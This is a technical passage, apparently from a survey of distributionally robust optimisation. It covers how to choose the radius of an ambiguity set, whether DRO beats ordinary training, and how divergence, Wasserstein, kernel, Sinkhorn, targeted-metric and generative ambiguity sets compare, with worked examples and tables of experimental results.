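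### Divergence balls need a radius of order 1/N

Profile inference adapts an older method, Art Owen's empirical likelihood, which reweights the samples instead of moving them. To test whether a number θ could be the true mean loss of a fixed model, we look for the smallest divergence that gives the samples a weighted mean of θ. For the χ² divergence, as long as no weight has to become negative, the answer is

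(θ − m)² / σ²

where m and σ² are the mean and variance of the losses on the samples. If θ is the true mean, the central limit theorem implies that N times this quantity approaches the square of a standard Gaussian variable. That square is below 3.84 with probability 95%, so a ball of radius

r = 3.84/N

contains a reweighting with the true mean in about 95% of cases.

For a fixed model, the largest and smallest expected losses in this ball are m ± √(r·σ²), which equals m ± 1.96·σ/√N, the usual confidence interval. Suppose the five losses of the running example came from 500 samples in the same proportions, with mean 2 and variance 2. The radius would be 0.00768, and the interval would run from 1.88 to 2.12. For a KL ball, the required radius is about half as large, 1.92/N. The interval is valid even if the ball does not contain P.

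Duchi and colleagues extend this from the mean loss of one model to the lowest expected loss any candidate model can achieve. The upper end of their interval is the optimal value of the DRO problem, and the lower end comes from minimising over both the model and the weights in the ball. If a single w is optimal under P, the probability that the interval contains the true value approaches exactly 95% as N grows. For an upper bound alone, r = 2.71/N is enough. The method does not require a variance estimate. If losses are never negative, the lower end of this interval is never negative either, whereas the lower end of the usual interval can be.

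The interval is for the true loss of the best possible model. The trained model's true loss may be higher, and bounding the true loss of all models at once requires a radius of order d·log N/N, as in the earlier guarantee for χ² balls.

### Cross-validation

In practice, users often set the radius by cross-validation, as Gao acknowledges. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the training data into five parts. For each candidate radius, they train on four parts and measure the loss on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They then retrain on all five parts with the radius that had the lowest average loss.

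Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used this method in their experiments, even though they had proved a formula for the radius. The method needs none of the unknown constants, and it can choose the label-moving cost κ at the same time as the radius. With eight candidate radii and five values of κ, they needed 200 fits for each kernel setting.

Theory can still narrow the search. For least squares with p between 2 and ∞, there is no reason to try a radius above the one at which all weights become zero. If the model has more parameters than samples, Stefansson and colleagues also show how to use a convex program to compute the radius up to which DRO still fits the training data exactly. This lower threshold is the same for every p above 2 and usually higher for p = 2.

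Another possible starting point is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to find a limit that a new error will stay below with, say, 90% probability. It sets this limit slightly above the 90% quantile of the past errors to allow for the finite sample. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes this increase as a reference for the scale of the radius. This does not give a certified radius, because conformal prediction controls a single quantile and does not ensure that the ball contains P.

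Cross-validation takes extra computation, and the worst-case loss at the radius it selects is no longer guaranteed to bound the true loss. The held-out data also come from the same distribution as the training data, so cross-validation does not measure how well a radius protects against a different distribution.

### When the radius should not shrink

If the aim is to prevent overfitting, the radius should shrink as samples accumulate. But an attacker who can alter an image by a certain amount does not become weaker as the training set grows, so Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study a fixed radius. Their target is the worst-case loss over a ball centred at P, rather than the expected loss under P, and they examine how well the worst-case loss over a ball around the samples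 approximates it.

For losses between 0 and β that change at a limited rate with the inputs, they prove that the optimal value computed from the samples exceeds the true one by less than

a complexity term + ε

with probability at least 1 − exp(−2Nε²/β²). The same bound holds in the other direction. The complexity term depends on the class of models and approaches zero under suitable assumptions. With β = 1 and 10,000 samples, ε is about 0.012 at 95% confidence. The theorem covers transport costs that previous guarantees did not, including costs that let inputs move freely up to a limit and charge for any distance beyond it.

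The paper also gives the first such guarantees for transport-regularised divergences, in which the adversary reweights the samples and then moves them, with one budget for both. These results apply only to classification and require enough samples from every class, because each class adds a term to the probability that the bound fails. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, that term is at least 14% with 10,000 samples but can be below 0.01% with 50,000.

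## Whether it predicts better than ordinary training

A robust model can beat ERM without a penalty and still predict no better than a model trained with ordinary regularisation. For linear models, a 1-Wasserstein ball with fixed labels and unbounded inputs gives exactly a norm penalty, so DRO can improve on ordinary penalties only with a set that leads to a different objective, such as a set that allows label flips. Both comparisons assume that new data follow the training distribution. If the distribution changes after training, it may be worth losing some accuracy on the old distribution to gain accuracy on the new one.

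Distributionally robust optimisation can predict much better than unpenalised ERM when data are scarce, as it did in simulations by Blanchet and colleagues. In those simulations, however, using the same penalty with a weight chosen by cross-validation did slightly better still.

### Handwritten digits

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues ran an early comparison with ordinary penalties. They trained linear support vector machines (SVMs) to tell apart three pairs of similar handwritten digits: 1 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. In each of 100 trials, they trained on 500 random images and tested on the remaining 12,000. They measured the distance between two images by the largest difference in any pixel, and added κ if the labels differed. They set κ to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or ∞, where ∞ gives the standard SVM with a 1-norm penalty.

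Setting κ = 0.25 gave the best accuracy at every radius. Its peak accuracy was only slightly higher than the standard SVM's, but its accuracy stayed close to that peak over a much wider range of radii, which should make the radius easier to choose. Both did better than an SVM with no penalty across a wide range of radii. These results show what the best settings could achieve, but those settings were chosen using the test images.

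In a second experiment, the researchers used kernels and chose all settings by five-fold cross-validation on the training images. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, with the standard deviation across the 100 trials.

| Kernel | SVM | 1 and 7 | 3 and 8 | 4 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Standard | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 95.2 ± 0.4 | 95.0 ± 0.4 |
| Polynomial | Robust | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.4 | 96.5 ± 0.4 |
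| Laplacian | Standard | 98.3 ± 0.5 | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 95.8 ± 0.6 |
| Laplacian | Robust | 98.5 ± 0.4 | 96.8 ± 0.4 | 96.0 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian | Standard | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.3 | 96.8 ± 0.4 |
| Gaussian | Robust | 99.2 ± 0.2 | 97.2 ± 0.3 | 96.9 ± 0.4 |

The robust SVM has the higher average in all nine comparisons. With the Gaussian kernel, which is the best choice for both methods on every pair, it gains 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, which is 12 to 24 images out of 12,000. With the polynomial kernel, it gains 1.8 and 1.5 points on the two harder pairs, but this only brings it roughly level with the standard Gaussian SVM.

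### Small data sets and photographs

The same paper compares linear SVMs on ten standard data sets of up to 1,000 samples, again over 100 trials. It measures the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Without a penalty, the AUC averaged 81.1% across the ten data sets.

| Distance between inputs | Standard SVM | Robust SVM |
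|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any feature | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| Euclidean | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Sum of absolute changes | 81.7% | 82.2% |

The robust SVM had the higher AUC in 24 of the 30 comparisons and the lower AUC in five, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent across all data sets. Switching the standard SVM to a Euclidean penalty gains about as much as allowing label flips.

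One test used features computed by a pretrained neural network to recognise 20 kinds of object in 9,963 photographs. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the photographs that contain an object above the rest, rose from 69.9% to 70.7%. Four kinds of object account for nearly all of this gain, and the other 16 changed by less than half a point. The researchers also retrained the network's last layer with five penalties. A penalty with a robust interpretation did best, at 71.2%, compared with 70.9% for the ordinary squared penalty, but another such penalty did worst, at 70.4%.

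### Why large samples favour ERM

There is a general argument against expecting distributionally robust optimisation to predict any better than ordinary training when there is enough data and the distribution doesn't change. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) studies the excess loss, which is the trained model's true expected loss minus the lowest that any candidate model could achieve. The excess loss is random because it depends on which samples were drawn.

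Lam compares these random losses by second-order stochastic dominance. A random loss A is at least as good as B in this sense if

E[u(A)] ≤ E[u(B)] for every convex, nondecreasing function u

Taking u(t) = t compares the means, while steeper functions give more weight to bad outcomes. Equivalently, B has the same distribution as A plus a nonnegative amount, plus noise that has mean zero whatever the values of the other two terms. Anyone who dislikes both higher losses and more uncertainty prefers A.

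Lam proves that, in the limit, N times the excess loss of ERM is at least as good as that of φ-divergence DRO, 1-Wasserstein DRO or ordinary regularisation. Let λ be the penalty weight, which is proportional to ρ for Wasserstein sets and √r for divergence sets. The theorem assumes the following:

- The samples are independent draws from the distribution on which we will use the model, and the number of parameters stays fixed as N grows.
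- The expected loss is smooth, with zero gradient at the best parameters w\*. Lam also extends the result to problems with constraints.
- As N grows, λ shrinks to zero, at any rate.
- The fitted parameters differ from w\* by an average of N independent terms with mean zero, plus a bias λK, plus smaller terms. The bias must raise the expected loss to second order.

The proof is easiest to follow with one parameter. By the central limit theorem, the average of N terms is approximately Y/√N, where Y is Gaussian with mean zero. Let λ = a/√N, and let h be the second derivative of the expected loss at w\*. Then

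N · excess loss ≈ (h/2)(Y + aK)² = (h/2)Y² + (h/2)a²K² + h·a·K·Y

The first term is the excess loss of ERM. The second is never negative. The third has mean zero given Y², because Y and −Y are equally likely. DRO therefore adds a fixed amount and some noise to the excess loss, which is the equivalent condition above. For example, if h = 2, Y has variance 1 and aK = 0.5, the mean excess loss rises from 1 to 1.25 and its variance rises from 2 to 3.

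If λ shrinks faster than 1/√N, both additional terms vanish and DRO becomes equivalent to ordinary training. If λ shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates and DRO is clearly worse. The radii that give confidence bounds on the loss, with ρ of order 1/√N or r of order 1/N, fall between these cases, so choosing a radius to obtain such a bound generally makes predictions somewhat less accurate. The theorem does not apply when the bias is zero, as in the earlier least-squares example with χ² sets.

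Lam's theorem is compatible with the classical result that a suitable ridge penalty always lowers the mean squared error of linear regression. The theorem concerns the leading term, of order 1/N, while the gain from the ridge penalty is of order 1/N². For example, suppose we estimate a mean whose true value is 1 from N samples with variance 1. The sample mean has an expected squared error of 1/N. Adding the penalty λw² with the best weight, λ = 1/N, lowers it to 1/(N + 1), an improvement of 9% with 10 samples but only 0.1% with 1,000.

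### What the argument leaves out

People often use DRO in situations that the theorem does not cover. With 300 features and 350 samples, for instance, N is not large relative to the number of parameters. According to Lam, other methods can beat ERM when samples are small, when a high-dimensional problem has few relevant features, and when the loss is nonsmooth in certain ways. Some users also care more about a reliable upper bound on the loss than about the lowest possible loss. If the distribution changes after training, the first assumption fails.

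However, robust training does not always help when data are scarce. In *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (SAA, or sample average approximation, is another name for ERM), Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) study smooth problems with moderate samples. They find that a small amount of robustness can lower or raise the expected loss, depending partly on whether it makes the fitted decision vary less or more between training sets. When robustness hurts, optimising against the best nearby distribution instead of the worst one helps. In either case, the largest gain is of order 1/N², where N is the sample size.

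In one example, a shop buys an item for 9 and sells it for 10, with 30 samples of past demand. Over 5,000 simulated data sets, the shop earned 189 on average using ERM, and no robust solution earned more. The best optimistic solution earned 193. But optimistic solutions are more sensitive to errors in the distribution, and it is hard to tell from the data whether to be optimistic. With 15 samples, a standard resampling method made the right choice only 49% of the time.

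### A large cut in variance for a small rise in the mean

A small radius changes the spread of the losses much more than their mean. For example, with the squared loss and the samples 0, 0 and 3, ERM estimates 1. DRO with a χ² ball gives a higher estimate, which lowers the largest loss.

| Radius r | Estimate | Mean loss | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.005 | 1.1 | 2.01 | 1.28 |
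| 0.02 | 1.2 | 2.04 | 0.72 |

The first step raises the mean by 0.5% and cuts the variance by 36%. The mean loss is flat at the ERM solution, so a small move of size s raises it only in proportion to s². The variance is generally not flat there, so it falls in proportion to s. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) proves that this pattern holds for smooth divergences and convex losses, including on new data.

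They illustrate it with two applications, using resampling to estimate performance on new data. For logistic regression on 569 breast cancer samples, the setting with the best mean improved the log-likelihood by 1.1% and reduced its variance by 33%. For a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of returns, ERM had a higher mean utility than every robust solution. Cross-validation on the mean alone would therefore have rejected a robust portfolio with 42% less variance and only 0.07% less expected utility than ERM.

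Lam questions how much this variance matters. If a model makes 10,000 independent predictions, the standard deviation of the average loss is only a hundredth of that for a single prediction. A user who minds large individual losses can also build that preference into the loss function.

The variance matters more if the distribution may change. In the example, suppose the share of 3s rises from a third to a half. The mean loss is then 2.5 for the estimate of 1 and 2.34 for the estimate of 1.2, so the robust estimate is better. If the share instead falls to a quarter, the robust estimate is worse, at 1.89 compared with 1.75. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the penalty as a measure of how sensitive the expected loss is to such changes. They recommend choosing the radius by plotting the mean loss against this sensitivity, and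 they expect any improvement in the mean loss to be small.

### When reweighting returns the same classifier

In classification, protection against reweighted samples can have no effect at all. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, start with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. All errors have the same loss, so the worst-case error rate over a divergence ball depends only on the fraction of samples the classifier gets wrong. For a χ² ball and an error rate e, it is

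e + √(r · e(1 − e))

until it reaches 1. With r = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 31%, and 20% becomes 48%. The worst case is higher for both classifiers, but their order is unchanged. The same holds for any two classifiers and any φ-divergence as long as the worst case stays below 1, so the classifier with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error.

Training usually replaces the 0–1 loss with a convex one, such as the logistic loss, but the problem remains. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, an optimal DRO classifier predicts each input's most likely label under the training distribution. With limited data, for binary classification, the parameters learned by DRO are also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss.

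For example, suppose the optimal multiplier λ for a KL ball is 1, so that a sample with loss ℓ has weight proportional to e^ℓ. The weighted gradient e^ℓ · ∇ℓ is the gradient of e^ℓ. For the logistic loss, ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)) with margin m, e^ℓ is 1 + e^(−m), the exponential loss plus a constant. So DRO amounts to ordinary training with the exponential loss, which is far more sensitive to outliers. At a margin of −5, the logistic loss is 5.0 and the exponential loss is 148.

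A steeper loss can still change the decision boundary of a restricted model, such as a linear one. This is consistent with Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, where reweighting reduced errors on rare classes. But the theory does not guarantee that the change helps when the data distribution shifts.

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by reweighting whole groups, as in group DRO, so the adversary cannot pick out only the misclassified samples. Suppose two groups are equally large. One classifier has error rates of 2% and 20%, and another has 12% in both. The first has the lower average error, 11%, so it is the better classifier under ERM and individual reweighting. With a χ² ball of radius 0.5 over the groups, the first has a worst-case error of 17.4%, while the second stays at 12%.

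The researchers tested linear classifiers with a KL ball of radius 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows five of their twelve comparisons, with test errors at the original group proportions and at the worst proportions in the ball.

| Data set and groups | ERM, original | Individual, original | Group, original | ERM, worst | Individual, worst | Group, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
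| Adult, classes | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter, classes | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST, classes | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups, subcategories | 19.0% | 20.6% | 23.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |

Individual reweighting had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons, and it usually did not improve the worst case. Group reweighting had the lowest worst-case error in eleven of the twelve, though its ordinary error was usually higher. The test favours group reweighting, because the shifts used the same groups and radius as the training. In practice, the user must know in advance which groups may become more common.

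### Benchmarks with shifted data

On real data, the shift may look nothing like the worst distribution in the set. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared DRO with other methods on tables of records. On shifted data for predicting sepsis, DRO, a plain neural network and CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, all had an accuracy of 92.5%. For unemployment, the figures were 96.1%, 96.0% and 96.2% respectively. A version of DRO that used the labels as groups reached only 92.6% on unemployment, although overall accuracy barely reflects improvements on a rare class.

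Changing the model can improve accuracy in the worst group without robust training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) measures average accuracy and worst-group accuracy on five data sets. Across the five data sets, a plain network trained by ERM had a mean of 72.1% for average accuracy and 44.7% for worst-group accuracy. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 72.9% and 46.0%, and TabICL, a pretrained model for tables, reached 73.6% and 47.5%.

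DRO with Wasserstein sets predicted better than ERM in a regression test in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025). With no shift, the average squared loss was 0.97 for DRO and 1.09 for ERM. With a shift probability of 25%, the losses were 1.22 and 1.29. The advantage was largest without a shift, so regularisation probably accounts for much of it.

A set designed around the expected shift may have a better chance of improving on ERM. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests a version of DRO that allows both the inputs and their relationship to the outputs to change. It improved on ERM in predicting which customers would leave a company and which patients would die. But the paper warns that if the shift is larger than the differences between the training environments suggest, the method's performance can deteriorate much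 as ERM's does. When the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the error bounds in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) favour DRO over robust satisficing, a related method that starts from a target loss instead of a radius.

Combining ambiguity sets can also help. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained neural network classifiers from noisy moments and histograms instead of clean individual records. Requiring the distribution to lie in both sources' ambiguity sets roughly halved the gap to the best achievable performance, compared with using either set alone.

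## The families of ambiguity sets compared

Moment sets leave out most of the information in the data, divergence sets exclude distributions that put weight on new inputs, and Wasserstein sets are tractable only for certain losses. Several newer sets ease one of these limitations but usually have another.

### Kernel sets

We can compare two distributions by choosing a class of test functions and finding the largest difference between their averages:

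D(Q, P̂) = sup over f in the class of { E_Q[f(z)] − E_P̂[f(z)] }

where P̂ is the empirical distribution. A distance of this kind is an integral probability metric. Functions with values between 0 and 1 give total variation, and functions with Lipschitz modulus at most 1 give the 1-Wasserstein distance. Functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel's function space give the maximum mean discrepancy, which equals the distance between the two distributions' average feature vectors.

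Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, study balls of radius ε in this distance. If the loss belongs to the function space, then ℓ/‖ℓ‖ is one of the test functions, so

worst-case loss ≤ training loss + ε · ‖ℓ‖

The penalty is on the norm of the loss as a function of the data, whereas ordinary kernel methods penalise the norm of the model. The average loss on the sample plus this penalty is only an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. Suppose the only sample is 0 and the loss is exp(−z²), which is also the Gaussian kernel between 0 and z. This loss has norm 1 and equals 1 at the sample, so the bound is 1 + ε, but the worst-case expected loss is at most 1 because the loss never exceeds 1.

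The ball needs a radius of only order 1/√N to contain the true distribution, in any dimension. With a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, ε = 0.044 is enough. However, a large ‖ℓ‖ can offset this small radius. Every function in the Gaussian kernel's space is smooth, so the space does not contain the absolute loss, and the norms of smooth approximations to it grow without limit as the approximations improve.

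Even the squared loss needs extra analysis, because the square of a function in the space may lie outside it. Staib and Jegelka show that the square belongs to the space of a narrower Gaussian kernel, and they bound its norm there. For kernel ridge regression, this bound reproduces the standard guarantee on the true loss up to a constant. The bound also motivates penalising the norm of f² instead of the squared norm of f, which gave a lower loss in a small simulation when the penalty weight was well chosen.

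Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do not need the loss to be in the function space. They prove that, for data in a closed and bounded set S, the DRO problem is equivalent to

minimise over w, f₀, f: f₀ + (1/N) · Σᵢ f(zᵢ) + ε · ‖f‖

subject to f₀ + f(z) ≥ ℓ(w; z) for every z in S

This is the moment dual with a function f replacing the combination of finitely many moments. With the kernel (1 + z·z′)² and a radius of zero, the ambiguity set is the one that fixes means and covariances.

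The problem is convex if the loss is convex in w, but it has infinitely many constraints. Zhu and colleagues impose them at M chosen points, which for the absolute loss of a linear model gives a second-order cone program. This restricts the adversary to those points, so the computed worst case can be too low. In one of their examples, the only sample is 0, the loss at w = 0 is max(0, |z| − 1), and the radius is about 1.12. Checking the constraint only at the sample gives a worst-case loss of 0, but the distribution with half its mass at z = 0 and half at z = 2 is also in the ball and has an expected loss of 1/2.

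If the adversary can only reweight the training samples, a kernel ball becomes a set of allowed weights, and shifting weight between similar samples uses little of the budget. When the kernel is so narrow that no two samples are similar, Staib and Jegelka recover the variance penalty, √(N · ε² · variance), for small radii.

### Sinkhorn sets

Even if the true distribution is continuous, the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around N samples is typically discrete, with at most N + 1 atoms. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, rule out such distributions by adding an entropy term to the transport cost:

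distance = inf over π of { E_π[c(z, z′)] + τ · KL(π ‖ P̂ × ν) }

Here c is the cost of a move, τ > 0 is the entropy weight and ν is a reference measure, such as ordinary volume. If ν is volume, a plan that sends a sample to a single point has infinite divergence, so the adversary has to spread each sample's mass. The dual is

inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λτ · (1/N) · Σᵢ log ∫ exp( (ℓ(z) − λc(zᵢ, z)) / (λτ) ) dν(z) }

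This replaces the maximum over z in the Wasserstein dual with a smooth average, which approaches that maximum as τ goes to zero. No algorithm has to find the maximum, so the loss does not need concave pieces, only tails light enough for the integral to be finite. For losses that are convex in w, Wang and colleagues give a stochastic algorithm that comes within δ of the optimum using on the order of 1/δ² random draws, up to logarithmic factors. If there are only finitely many possible data points, the problem is an exponential cone program, a convex program that also allows constraints of the form a·exp(b/a) ≤ c, and interior-point methods can solve it.

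The entropy term changes the problem even at the smallest radius for which the ambiguity set is not empty. If c is half the squared distance and ν is volume, the set at that radius contains only the distribution obtained by adding Gaussian noise of variance τ to every sample. In the running example with slope 2, fixed outputs and τ = 0.01, this noise raises the mean absolute loss from 2 to about 2.03. With the squared loss, it adds exactly τw², which is the ridge penalty. At larger radii, Wang and colleagues find an exact norm penalty for losses that are linear in the data.

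The user now has to choose τ and the reference measure ν as well as the radius. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) shows that the worst-case distribution moves towards ν as τ grows. When τ is large, the result therefore depends more on ν than on the data.

### Moving and reweighting together

The adversary can also reweight the samples and move them, with one budget for both, as in the sets that Birrell and Shen study. For the KL divergence, the dual is

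inf over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log( (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/λ) ) }

where sᵢ is the largest value of ℓ(z) − λc(zᵢ, z) over z. In the running example with slope 2, let the cost be the distance an input moves. A small budget r raises the mean loss by about √(2r · variance) if the adversary spends it on reweighting, but by only 2r if it goes on moving inputs. The adversary therefore only reweights until r reaches about 0.22, and spends any further budget on moves. The balance depends on the units of the inputs, so the user should scale the transport cost deliberately.

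### Sets built from the losses

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, use the candidate models' own losses as test functions. Their set contains every distribution Q with

E_Q[ℓ(v; z)] ≤ training loss of v + ε for every candidate model v

and a limited second moment. The motivation is that two distributions can be far apart in Wasserstein distance and still give every model the same expected loss. A radius of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for the set to contain the true distribution in any dimension, even for some losses with heavier tails than the usual Wasserstein guarantees allow. For piecewise affine losses, imposing the constraint at randomly drawn candidate models gives finite conic programs.

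However, the set can regularise very little. The constraint also applies to the model being trained, so its worst-case loss lies between its training loss and its training loss plus ε. For linear regression with the absolute loss, the worst-case loss is exactly the training loss plus ε if the second-moment limit is loose enough, because moving every output by ε away from the model's prediction raises that model's mean loss by ε and no other model's by more. Every model then has the same penalty, so DRO returns the ERM solution. It provides an upper bound on the true loss but no protection against overfitting.

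### Generative adversaries

A Wasserstein adversary can turn an image or a trajectory into one that no real process would produce. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) instead lets the adversary change the parameters of a diffusion model, a network that produces artificial data by removing noise step by step. The ambiguity set limits the model's reconstruction loss, which measures how far its reconstructions are from the original data.

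They trained models to forecast electricity emissions on Californian data from 2023 and 2024, then tested them on 14 other combinations of year and region. Their method's mean squared error averaged 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0342 for a Wasserstein method and 0.0288 for a KL set. Adding artificial data from a diffusion model to ordinary training lowered its error to 0.0271, so part of the gain comes from the generated data rather than from optimising against the worst-case distribution.

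In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) restrict the adversary to a family of generators within a Sinkhorn radius of the original one. They tested this set on 200 tasks in which a robot plans a route around pedestrians whose movements a generator predicts. The robot collided in 22 tasks without robustness, 14 with a KL set, 11 with the generative set and 34 with a Wasserstein set. It reached its goal in 195 tasks with the generative set and 142 with the Wasserstein set.

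The same paper tested Wen and Yang's method on ordering retail stock. The method led to excessive orders, with an average cost of 1,712, compared with 1,230 without robustness and 1,203 for the new method. For both generative sets, the inner problem is generally not concave, so the algorithms may miss the worst distribution and the loss they compute is not a guaranteed bound.

### The families side by side

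The table assumes the loss is convex in w, except in the last row. "Shrinks to the truth" means that, with suitable settings, only the true distribution remains in the ambiguity set as data accumulate.

| Family | What the adversary may do | Penalty, and whether it is exact | Finite program | Condition on the loss | Shrinks to the truth? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment | Choose any distribution with the given means and covariances | Varies with the loss; ridge for squared loss with uncertain covariances (exact) | Semidefinite, sometimes second-order cone | Concave pieces or quadratic in the data | No | Ignores everything except the moments |
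| Divergence | Reweight the samples | √(r · variance) for χ²; exact for small r | Linear, second-order or exponential cone | None in the data | Yes | No new inputs; more weight on outliers |
| Wasserstein | Move the samples | Norm of w; exact for linear models with p = 1, fixed outputs and unbounded inputs | Linear or second-order cone | Concave pieces, or a linear model with a suitable loss | Yes, but slowly if the ball must contain the truth | Often just an ordinary penalty; hard for neural networks |
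| Kernel | Change the average features slightly | ε · ‖ℓ‖; upper bound | Second-order cone, at chosen points | In the function space, for the penalty only | Yes, with a suitable kernel | Needs a grid of points |
| Sinkhorn | Spread and move the samples | Norm penalty for linear losses (exact) | Exponential cone for finitely many outcomes | Light tails | Only if τ also shrinks | Two more choices, τ and ν |
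| Targeted metric | Raise no candidate's loss by more than ε | Between 0 and ε; constant for absolute loss | Conic, at sampled models | Piecewise affine | Not in general, but the losses converge | May not regularise |
| Generative | Change a generator's parameters | No general formula | None | Differentiable in practice | Only if the generator fits the truth | No certified worst case |

### The same five samples under each set

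In the running example with the absolute loss, the sets give the following results. Their radii have different units, so comparing the worst-case losses does not show which family is more cautious.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case loss at slope 2 | Slope that training selects |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution only (ERM) | 2 | Any from 1 to 2 |
| Means and covariances fixed | 2.45 | 1.5 |
| χ², r = 0.02 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
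| KL, r = 0.01 | About 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Total variation on the samples, r = 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Worst 40% of samples | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1-Wasserstein, ρ = 0.1, outputs fixed | 2.2 | 1 |
| Targeted metric, ε = 0.2 | 2.2 | Any from 1 to 2 |

All four reweighting sets select a slope of 1.5 because of a symmetry in the data. For slopes between 1 and 2, the losses at w and at 3 − w are the same five numbers in a different order. The worst-case loss doesn't depend on that order, so it is the same at both slopes. Because it is also convex in the slope, it is no higher at their midpoint, 1.5, than at either of them.

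The χ² and Wasserstein sets both give 2.2 at slope 2. The χ² penalty depends on the variance of the losses and the Wasserstein penalty on the slope, and the variance here also happens to be 2.

Changing the outputs can make the two worst cases differ. If the outputs were 4, 0, 6, 2 and −2, every residual at slope 2 would be 2. Reweighting equal losses doesn't change their average, so the χ² worst case would fall to 2, while the Wasserstein worst case would stay at 2.2. If instead the outputs were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the slope were 0, the losses would again be 0 to 4, and the χ² worst case would be 2.2. But a model with slope 0 predicts the same value for every input, so moving the inputs wouldn't change the losses, and the Wasserstein worst case would be 2.

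A small χ² penalty therefore means the model does about equally well on all the samples, and a small Wasserstein penalty means its predictions barely change when the inputs change. A model can have either property without the other.

### Choosing a set

A moment set is the natural choice when only summaries of the data are available. Means and covariances are enough to formulate the minimax probability machine or a semidefinite program. When those summaries are estimated from a small sample, the set should also allow for errors in them.

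If some subgroups are under-represented and the user knows which samples belong to them, group DRO protects them most directly. If the groups are unknown, the conditional value-at-risk still bounds the mean loss of any group that makes up at least a share α of the samples, because that loss cannot exceed the mean over the share α of samples with the highest losses. In the running example, no group of two or more samples can have a mean loss above 3.5 at slope 2. This bound covers only the training data, so a flexible network also needs a penalty or early stopping. The user should also compare the result with ordinary training on held-out data from the rare groups.

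For perturbed inputs, a Wasserstein set is the usual starting point, and its order p and distance should match the perturbation. If an attacker can change every pixel of every image by up to a fixed amount, p = ∞ is appropriate, with distance measured by the largest change in any pixel. If errors are small on average but occasionally large, a finite p is more suitable. A Sinkhorn set is worth trying when maximising the loss over the inputs is intractable, and a generative set when most perturbations would produce impossible data. Training with either of these two sets relies on an approximation, which the user also has to check.

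When labels are unreliable, the ambiguity set has to allow them to change, as does a Wasserstein set with a finite label-moving cost κ or a total variation ball around each label. A divergence set can make the problem worse by giving mislabelled samples more weight. If some training samples are corrupt, it may be wrong to optimise against the worst distribution in the set. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimising against the best one instead recovers many estimators from robust statistics, which studies how to limit the influence of outliers. With a divergence set, the best distribution gives less weight to the samples that fit badly. That helps if those samples are errors, but it harms a rare group whose samples are correct. The user cannot distinguish these cases from the losses alone and has to inspect the samples.
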